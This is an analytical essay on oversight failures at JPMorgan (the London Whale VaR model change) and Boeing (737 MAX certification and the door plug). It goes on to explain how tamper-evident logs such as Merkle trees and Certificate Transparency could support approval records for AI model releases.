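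On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank-wide breach lasted four days. On 23 January JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million instead of ordering the traders to reduce their holdings. The email asking for their approval said that a new model, expected within days, would cut the investment office's VaR by 44%. Dimon later told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk staff.

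Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, had designed the new model. It was his first VaR model, and he felt "rushed" by his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. On the day Dimon approved the higher limit, Martin-Artajo wrote to Hagan about keeping up the pressure on the bank's validators.

The validators belonged to the bank's risk division, not the investment office. They found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines and the developers never completed the work. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months, but it did very little of this testing before approving the new model on 30 January.

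The bank first applied the new model to the trading day of 27 January, and it gave a VaR of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model. The change moved the traders from $37 million over their permanent limit to $29 million under it, without their selling anything. Someone had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million along with the change, but the bank left it at $95 million. A $70 million limit would still have been looser than the old one, because the new model halved the VaR figure and an equally strict limit would have been about $48 million.

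JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give the traders more room. It said it had been planning the change for over a year, partly to prepare for new international capital rules, and that its staff thought the old model overstated risk. Hagan pointed out that the bank hadn't lost more than the old VaR on any day in the previous year, when it should have expected to do so about a dozen times. That was a good reason to examine the old model, but it didn't show that the new one was reliable. The new model depended on data that Hagan typed into spreadsheets by hand, and it contained a calculation error that made markets look calmer than they were. The bank went back to the old model in May.

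The traders also had a reason to want lower figures. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo had proposed a $13 billion cut to a number that determines how much capital the bank must hold. More than half of the cut would have come from changing models rather than holdings.

The investment office had limits or warning levels on five risk measures, including VaR, and breached them more than 330 times between 1 January and 30 April. By mid-April it exceeded one credit-risk limit by more than 1,000%. In late February a separate measure, which estimates losses in a very bad year, put the possible loss at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, a senior risk officer in the investment office, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The actual loss was close to that estimate, partly by luck, since the measure was never meant as a forecast.

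A reader of an accurate inventory entry would have seen warning signs on the day the bank approved the model: its developer worked for its users, some inputs were typed in by hand, and the main corrections from its validation were still missing. But the standard entry has no place for the most suspicious fact, that the new model would roughly halve the reported risk. The investigators recommended that regulators look into any model that substantially lowers reported risk. An AI company's approval record could have a similar line for any change to a test that makes a model look much safer than the previous test did.

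### What the directors heard

The risk committee of JPMorgan's board met on 20 March 2012. By then the portfolio had almost tripled in size since the start of the year and had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, attended with its new chief risk officer, Irvin Goldman, as well as Hogan and his deputy. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, nobody told the directors about the trading strategy, the growing losses or the broken limits. Three days later Drew ordered the traders to stop trading.

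The four executives may not all have known how bad things were. Hogan told the investigators that he hadn't focused on the portfolio until the press reported on it in April. But he had approved the higher limit in January, so he at least knew about that breach. Notices of bank-wide breaches went by email to Dimon and other top executives. If a member of the board's risk committee had also received them, that member would have known in January which office had caused the breach and could have asked Drew about it in March.

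Internal audit didn't protect the board either. The OCC later criticised JPMorgan's auditors for failing to identify unsafe practices in the investment office. Identifying such practices was the kind of work auditors were supposed to do for directors under the 2011 guidance.

After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan's board approved more systematic reports to its risk committee on model approvals, significant limits and what the bank did when traders exceeded them, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The risk committee would also have to agree before the bank hired or fired a chief risk officer, and internal audit would get more staff who understood risk. Dimon's pay for 2012 fell by half, to $11.5 million.

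### What the regulator had in its files

The OCC had 65 examiners working on site at JPMorgan. They had much of the information they needed to spot the problem.

| Information | Did the OCC receive it? | What its examiners did |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of all five limits in early 2012 | Yes, in regular reports | Apparently asked nothing and may not have read the reports |
| The new VaR model and the predicted 44% fall | Yes, in copies of internal emails | Asked nothing at the time |
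| The investment office's valuation reports for February and March | Only on request, in April | Failed to notice that they were missing |
| The investment office's new monthly management report | Only on request, in April | Failed to notice for about four months |
| Profits and losses for the derivatives portfolio | No, only combined figures | Didn't insist on detailed figures until May |
| An internal audit report mentioning a plan to expand derivatives trading | Yes, in March | Dismissed it |

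In late January the investment office's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told OCC examiners that the trading book was "decreasing in size", according to an examiner's notes. But the bank's internal auditors wrote in their report that the plan was to expand the derivatives book to at least $47 billion. An examiner who read the report in March discounted it because it was already out of date and Wilmot had told him otherwise.

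Wilmot later said that he had meant the capital measure, not the size of the holdings, and that he knew of no plan to expand them. The audit report also contained a wrong date, and its $47 billion figure was less than the portfolio already held. But the report contradicted what management had told the examiners. The examiner had both the summary and the audit report and believed the summary, although a phone call to the auditors might have shown which account was right.

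JPMorgan deserves much of the blame. It failed to get the OCC's approval for the new model when it should have, and it never described the portfolio's positions in its regular reports. In 2010, when the OCC told the investment office to document its investment decisions better, Drew objected for 45 minutes and argued that there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. For a few days in early 2012, JPMorgan stopped sending the OCC daily profit figures for a different division, the investment bank. The OCC learned that Dimon had ordered this because he thought the regulator was getting too much information.

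But the OCC also failed to use the access it had. It should have checked by December 2011 whether the investment office had improved its documentation, but put this off until autumn 2012. After repeated limit breaches in the first half of 2011, it asked why, got no details and did not follow up. After the press reports in April 2012, the OCC asked for the missing valuation reports, and the bank sent them the same day.

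An overseer therefore needs someone whose job is to read the regular reports, notice when one is missing and keep asking until they get an answer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no known staff who do this. Even 65 examiners weren't enough when nobody followed up the warnings, and extra records could have made things worse if they had added to the reports that examiners filed without acting on them. In its own review, the OCC recommended that examiners periodically compare reports from individual trading desks with what senior managers receive. An AI company's board could similarly check a few approvals each quarter against the executives' summaries of them.

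### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get a model changed. It drops much of the detail about who should read what.

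| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Receives regular reports and keeps model risk within its tolerance | No separate expectations |
| Internal audit | Verifies validation records and the inventory, and reports to the board or its delegate | Where a bank uses auditors for this, they assess whether its practices are rigorous and its staff follow policy |
| Inventory | Names the people responsible and gives validation dates, restrictions and exceptions | Contains enough information to understand the risks |
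| Use before full validation | Tight limits if there are serious faults; exceptions are temporary | Possible for reasons such as an urgent business need, with warnings and suitable controls |

The regulators wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". They also promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

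That exception is broad. In November 2012 the OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models an unsafe and unsound practice, and it could presumably do so again on the same facts. The change probably matters more before a loss, when an examiner finds that a bank has skipped a validation but can't yet show that this is unsafe. The provision for urgent needs is also risky, because JPMorgan's traders would have called their need for a new model urgent in January 2012.

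### Flexibility or separate reporting lines?

The regulators made the change because banks differ. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another that has different risks or uses the same model for a different purpose. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A small bank with a few simple models may not have enough specialists to staff a separate validation department, and a colleague's careful review could be better than a careless independent one.

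Banks had lobbied for a lighter approach. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the federal government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" that balanced prudent controls with the benefits of AI. Delay can also do harm, because criminals can keep exploiting a weak fraud-detection model while a bank spends, say, six months validating a better one. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the old guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also takes account of the risk of not using models.

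JPMorgan's experience gives some support to the regulators' view of organisational structure. Weiland originally reported to Drew, who also supervised the top traders. After regulators objected, JPMorgan made him report to the bank's chief risk officer from 2009, with only an indirect line to Drew. When investigators asked him whether this had made a practical difference, he said, "Not really." The bank's validators also worked outside the investment office, but JPMorgan's own task force found some evidence that they had hurried their review under pressure from the traders.

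A separate reporting line isn't enough, although Weiland's new line existed mostly on paper. Drew had hired him and wrote his 2010 performance review, and JPMorgan's task force found that he and Goldman felt accountable first to the investment office's managers. Goldman had worked for Drew before becoming the office's chief risk officer, and continued to report to her as well as to Hogan. The case would have been a better test of a separate reporting line if Drew had played no part in hiring, paying or promoting Weiland and Goldman. Aircraft engineers who check safety for a regulator while employed by the manufacturer face the same problem.

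The 2011 guidance had already advised banks to judge validators' independence by their actions and results, and treated separate reporting lines as one way to support that independence. The regulators could have kept both parts.

Reporting lines are also easier for an outsider to check than the quality of a validator's work. A director needs only a few documents to see who decides a validator's bonus, but may need another expert to judge whether the validation was rigorous. If the board waits for bad results to reveal poor validation, it may learn about the problem only after the bank has lost the money. It therefore seems wise for large banks, and for AI companies whose products could cause serious harm, to keep developers from deciding validators' pay and promotion, even if smaller firms need more freedom.

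### Generative AI

The 2026 guidance covers traditional statistical models and some kinds of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing. They still expect each bank to decide what controls such tools need. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the regulators for leaving banks to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

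In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They apparently hadn't done so by 9 July, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies had made an earlier request in March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, asking banks about suitable governance and controls for AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

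Many banks will buy generative AI from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic rather than build it. The 2026 guidance advises banks to validate the models it covers, including those they buy, even though a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods. A bank could voluntarily do the same for a chatbot by testing it on its own customers' questions. Its validators would still depend on the developer's system card for most of what they knew about the model's behavior before release.

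## Boeing: a board without safety reports and engineers who answered to the company

JPMorgan's executives didn't tell the board's risk committee about the growing losses. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety until 2019, after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

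Before the crashes, Boeing's directors received little regular information about safety, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of its checking to Boeing's own employees.

### What the law expects of directors

Delaware law sets the duties of Boeing's directors, as it does for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Uebler (2020) quotes a section that fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. Without a rule like this, few people would join a board, since no director can personally check every valuation or test.

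The section covers records as well as reports about them, so it doesn't favour summaries. But it gives a cautious director little reason to read the records behind a reassuring summary. A director who reads only the summary can rely on it in good faith, but one who finds a contradiction in the file can no longer do so and has to act on it.

Directors have to try to make sure that important information reaches them. Delaware's Court of Chancery described this duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company, and lawyers now call lawsuits over breaches of it Caremark claims. Directors can breach the duty by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they have. In either case shareholders have to show bad faith, so an honest attempt usually protects the directors even if it was clumsy.

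In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to product safety in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, which makes only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Its managers had received test reports of listeria in some factories, but board minutes showed no discussion of them, according to a note by the law firm Skadden (2019). The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The judges wrote that a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to monitor such a central risk.

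They also left directors great discretion over how to do it. A board could probably satisfy the rule with a quarterly safety summary written by management. Directors have to try to learn about the most serious risks, but they don't have to read the test results or talk to the testers.

### The lawsuit over the 737 MAX

Two public pension funds, one represented by the New York State Comptroller as trustee, accused Boeing's directors of the same failure with a more dangerous product. They alleged in their complaint that the board had developed no tools to monitor aircraft safety until 2019. By then both crashes had happened and regulators had grounded the whole fleet.

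In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the claim against the directors go ahead. Boeing's executives had sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but only when they chose to, and in her view that wasn't a reporting system. The directors had no regular way of receiving employees' safety complaints either. She also accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the directors had ignored a warning after the Lion Air crash. They first discussed the crash together more than three weeks later, on an optional call.

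At that stage a judge has to assume the shareholders' allegations are true, so Zurn didn't find that the directors had broken the law. The two sides settled two months later without a trial.

The shareholders' own lawyer, Joel Friedlander, thought that part of the case was weak. He said in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) that it would have been "very difficult" to hold any director liable for failing to set up a system that would have prevented the first crash. He thought the stronger claim was that the directors should have acted between the crashes, perhaps by grounding the aircraft. Friedlander had reason to stress the difficulties because he wanted the judge to approve a modest settlement. But he was probably right that a better report to the board in, say, 2016 might not have mentioned MCAS at all.

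The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, a little over 1% of the $20 billion or more that the 737 MAX's defects had cost Boeing. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. Friedlander told the court that the insurers' money would not have been available if the funds had insisted that individual directors pay. So the case gave future directors a reason to set up a safety committee, but little personal financial reason to do so.

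### What the settlement changed for the board

Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* lists several changes Boeing agreed to make to its board. At least three directors must know about aviation, engineering or product safety. The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer and Chief Compliance Officer must report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing created in 2019.

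These reports fill the gap that the funds complained about, though they still come from management. The settlement goes further by also providing for an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser who hears concerns from Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA. The clause, reproduced in Ombuds Blog (2021), requires the ombudsperson to meet the committee at least once a year in executive session, which normally means without management. The ombudsperson can also go straight to the committee at any time if management isn't dealing with a problem adequately.

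Clause 10 of OpenAI's agreement with California gives Zico Kolter no such contact. An ombudsperson could tell the directors about a problem that no executive had put in a report, and directors who didn't know which engineer to call could ask the ombudsperson.

But the ombudsperson reports to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, who is part of management. Boeing has to consult the committee before choosing or removing an ombudsperson, but doesn't need its consent. The settlement required the programme for only five years. Boeing set it up in 2022, so the obligation should end in 2027, and the company can then decide whether to continue the programme.

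### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for a new design, but the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. Congress has allowed the government to delegate some of this work since the 1920s. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer and supervised them itself. A 2005 rule let the FAA delegate the work to whole organisations, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

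The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes how this works. Boeing holds the authorisation, and a group of its employees, called the ODA unit, carries out the delegated tasks. When Boeing's designers submit a part with their calculations and test results, a unit member checks the submission against the regulations. If the part complies, the member can make an official finding on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff supervise the unit and may keep some decisions for themselves.

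While doing this work, a unit member is "legally distinct from, and must act independent of," Boeing. The company must give unit members enough authority and keep their other duties from interfering. But Boeing still employs them, so an engineer might reject a design and later the same day work for a manager who needs it approved.

The arrangement has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than outsiders could, and they can find a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

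The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX included a survey that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash, and a director who read the survey could have asked about it.

The FAA also accused Boeing's managers of interfering with unit members. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1,217,854, about 0.001% of its market value a year later. The FAA had originally also alleged that Boeing retaliated against a manager in the unit for reporting undue pressure. The *Settlement Agreement* dropped this allegation after "further investigation of the adequacy of the evidence" and cut the penalty by $33,333. Retaliation is difficult to prove, because a company can usually give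 another reason for a poor review or a missed promotion, but it also may not have happened here.

### The FAA group that didn't hear about MCAS

The FAA received some of the important information about MCAS, but it did not reach everyone there who needed it. Boeing first designed the software to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to much lower speeds. Boeing told the FAA staff who certified the design about this change, but did not tell the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need.

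In an agreement with Boeing, the US Department of Justice states that the company, through its employees, deceived the group about MCAS. The group believed that pilots would almost never encounter the software, so it removed MCAS from its report on training. Many pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

It is less clear who was to blame. Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who had told a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A jury acquitted him in 2022. In a 2021 agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing had admitted responsibility for its employees' conduct. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. But in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at the department's request.

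An executive could have truthfully told the board that the FAA knew about the change to MCAS. A director could have found the gap only by learning which FAA office had received the new description and when, and then asking whether the people who set the training requirements had seen it too. The FAA could also have found the gap by comparing what its own offices had been told. An AI company could leave the same gap if it briefs one government agency on a model's hacking ability but another agency decides who may use the model.

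In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and failed to tell the agency, though no rule required Boeing to share it. A right to speak to the regulator would have helped only if those employees had used it.

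### The reform of 2020 and whether staff trusted it

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act lets the FAA approve each unit member individually, where Boeing had previously chosen them. It also provides for FAA specialists to advise unit members. Neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. The act prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones like MCAS that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots.

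According to its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing put all its engineers under the chief engineer. Many had previously answered to the heads of its businesses. In 2021, Boeing also separated the administration of the ODA unit from the design engineers.

The Act required an expert panel to examine the results. The panel held more than 250 interviews, studied seven staff surveys and reported in February 2024. The FAA panel said Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still punish unit members through their pay and the rankings it uses to decide whom to furlough. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them if they spoke up.

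The examples were often small. Some employees didn't get a raise they expected after they brought up a safety concern, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The employees may have been wrong about why they didn't get the raise, but colleagues who believe it was retaliation will be more careful about what they report. This matters as much for AI staff under the whistleblower rules that some governments have since adopted. The separate reporting line for JPMorgan's risk officers had a similar weakness.

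The panel's own access to Boeing was only partly independent. All its requests went through two people the company had appointed. Its members signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from using assistants, although they had more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents to read. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The briefings may have been harmless advice about confidentiality, but a nervous engineer might have taken one as a warning. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made the panel's findings on retaliation too mild.

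The FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the report, a senator complained that interference was still happening and noted that the FAA had cut Boeing's time to produce a plan from six months to 90 days. Boeing needed deadlines, because it had promised the FAA in 2015 to set up a formal system for identifying and controlling hazards, and the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's airliner business only in 2020.

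In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after the unit member had decided the aircraft didn't comply. If true, such pressure was still occurring almost three years after Congress outlawed it for supervisors. But the events predate the panel's recommendations, so they don't show whether Boeing has improved since.

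The FAA evidently thought it had. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, and later that year let the company resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft. The best test of the direct route to the FAA would be to repeat the interviews and surveys with unit members and find out how many have used that route and what happened to their pay afterwards.

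### The door plug that nobody recorded

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the 737 MAX, a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, covered an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found in its final report in 2025 that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that keep the plug in place. In September 2023 workers had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed. Nobody created the record, so the inspection never took place.

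Boeing searched for a record and found none. Its security cameras had recorded over the video from those days. Investigators learned much of what they knew from a photograph employees had shared, which showed the plug back in place with no bolts in the three visible positions.

A director or an FAA inspector with the right to open every file at Boeing would have found nothing about the removal. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have helped either. Unit members could have reported only what they had seen or heard, even if they trusted the FAA completely. OpenAI's directors would have had the same problem with the test of GPT-4 in India.

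But Boeing did have a record of the damaged rivets and their repair. Someone who read it and knew the aircraft could have asked how the workers reached the rivets, then looked for the removal record that should have existed. An overseer can find some missing records by working out what other paperwork a recorded job should have produced.

Boeing's staff had also failed to follow the removal procedure before. The investigators blamed Boeing for not giving its workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow it consistently, and found that the FAA had contributed by failing to ensure that Boeing fixed a repeated problem. Audits and inspections did record the earlier lapses, and the directors would probably have learned more from a list of them than from the file on any single aircraft. Boeing could also have programmed its factory software to keep the rivet job open until someone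 had entered how the workers got to the rivets, so that it didn't rely on people remembering the procedure.

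## Tamper-evident logs: what Certificate Transparency shows

Boeing's file lacked the door plug record because nobody had made one. A file can also mislead because somebody later changed or deleted a record, and a tamper-evident log is a good technical solution to this problem. Browsers have relied on such public logs to check websites for about a decade, so there is practical experience of what the logs detect and miss.

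### Fingerprints and chains

The fingerprint that reveals a change is a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same code, but even the slightest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. A director who wrote down the hash of a test report in March can hash the report again in June to check that it hasn't changed.

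The hash of one file doesn't reveal that somebody has removed another. A hash chain solves this by hashing each new record together with the previous entry's hash, so the third hash depends on the first three records. Someone who changes the first record has to recalculate every later hash and ends up with a different final one.

A person who controls the log can recalculate the chain in seconds, so the chain is useful only if an overseer holds a copy of the final hash that this person can't change. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper on memory software for AI agents, describes a partial defence. The software stores the chain's length and final hash in a separate file, but the paper classes that file as "not a remote trust anchor" because it is on the same computer. An administrator of that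 computer could rewrite both the log and the file.

### A tree of eight approvals

A reader needs data from every later entry to check one record against a chain's final hash. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Suppose a log holds eight approval records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes | How the software computes them |
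|---|---|---|
| Records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | One hash for each record |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on |
| Fours | H1234, H5678 | H1234 is the hash of H12 and H34 together, and so on |
| Root | One hash | The hash of H1234 and H5678 together |

A regulator who holds the root can check that record 3 is in the log without reading the other seven records. The company provides record 3 and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The regulator hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result matches the root, record 3 was in the log when the company computed the root.

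The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million records needs about twenty hashes, since 2^20 is about a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

The tree also lets an overseer check that a company has only added to its log. Suppose the log held six records in March, and a director kept the root, which was the hash of H1234 and H56. By June the log holds eight records. The company now gives the director a consistency proof, made up of H1234, H56 and H78. The director hashes H1234 with H56, which must give the March root. The director then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and hashes H1234 with H5678, which must give the June root. If both roots match, the first six records are still there, unchanged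 and in the same order. If a manager had rewritten record 2 in May, the company could not find hashes that passed both checks.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate showing that it belongs to the bank. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Browsers accept the signatures of many such authorities, so one careless authority can endanger websites that have never dealt with it.

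Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation report for the Dutch interior ministry, describes how an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in summer 2011 and issued false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody posted the false Google certificate online. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

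Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Investigators therefore couldn't treat a log without suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened. Google had no independent list where it could look up certificates issued in its name.

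The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Several independent organisations run its public logs of certificates, which are built as Merkle trees. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the technical standard, explains that anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and that a log that can't supply it has malfunctioned.

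Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In the final standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling also wanted browsers eventually to refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Many browsers now require proof from at least two logs.

### Symantec's 23 certificates

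In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. A certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it, SecurityWeek reported. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the website owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations.

Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers then found several more certificates "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited again and reported 164 additional certificates, plus 2,458 for website names that nobody had ever registered. The corrected total was more than a hundred times the first figure. Symantec may have made an honest mistake, but outsiders could show that its report was wrong without asking it for any documents.

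The logs were also incomplete, because Google's Chrome browser then required logging only for certificates that involved a stricter identity check. Sleevi wrote that logging the others would have given much more insight, and Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. Google could insist on this because Chrome might otherwise show warnings to people visiting the websites of Symantec's customers. The Chrome team later proposed to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates altogether, over Symantec's strong objection, according to Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec*.

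A public log also needs somebody to read it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from the network company Cloudflare, which uses that address. Fina entered them in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and offers customers alerts about suspicious certificates, but it didn't notice these until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its alerts failed to cover numerical addresses, and it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to keep up with by hand.

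Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that its customers, who have turned on monitoring for more than 650,000 domains, also get too many alerts. The bank examiners at JPMorgan also had warnings they didn't follow up on. An overseer of AI approvals should probably get an alert only when something looks wrong, such as a release with no matching sign-off.

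### Why several people need the root

A dishonest log keeper can pass all the checks on a Merkle tree by keeping two trees. Suppose a company keeps two versions of its log that agree on the first five records, but record 6 shows that the review panel postponed a feature in the directors' version and approved the same feature in the regulator's. Each version has its own root, which all its proofs match. The directors and the regulator will discover the trick only if they compare roots.

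They can do this over the phone by reading out 64 characters. It is safer for the company to send each new root to several parties that don't depend on one another, such as a regulator, an outside auditor and a public timestamping service. Anyone who receives a proof can then ask another holder for the root and use consistency proofs to check that each root extends the one before.

Log keepers usually sign their roots so that nobody else can forge one. In December 2026 there was new reason to worry about some signatures. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials had not named the algorithms by 7 December (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

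In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended stronger alternatives before the discoveries. Neither inference concerns hash functions. Someone who learned to forge signatures could sign a false root, but couldn't change one that a regulator had already written down. A company starting an approval log now should still sign its roots with a newer method such as ML-DSA, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

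### An approval entry, field by field

An approval log would contain different information from a certificate log. Take the hypothetical assistant whose reviewers had approved only web browsing.

| Field | Contents for the browsing sign-off | What an overseer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the model's files, its standing instructions and its safeguard settings | Whether users received what the reviewers approved |
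| Evaluation report | Hash of the report, and of the version that staff tested | Whether anyone rewrote the results, or tested something else |
| Reviewers | Names, roles and reporting lines | Whom to question |
| Objections | "Do not release without a block on payments", with management's reply | Whether a summary softened the warning |
| Conditions | Payments blocked | Whether the released product has the block |
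| Decision | Browsing approved; memory postponed | Whether a manager claimed a wider approval |
| Time | When the panel decided, and when the log received the entry | Whether somebody added the approval after the launch |

The version field has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have different safeguards, but a hash of the model alone could be the same for both.

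*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar log. It records approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements such as confirmation that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, scope, any limits and supporting documents. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI that coordinates medical care, adds the policy versions that applied to each decision. This is worth copying because AI companies often rewrite their safety policies.

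AI companies have good reasons to keep many of these records secret, especially test reports on biological weapons, but they can publish or deposit the root and keep the entries private. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that puts only the root on a blockchain, a public ledger with many copies. But a blockchain isn't necessary. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests that an organisation could keep a signed internal log and periodically deposit evidence of the log's state with an outside transparency service.

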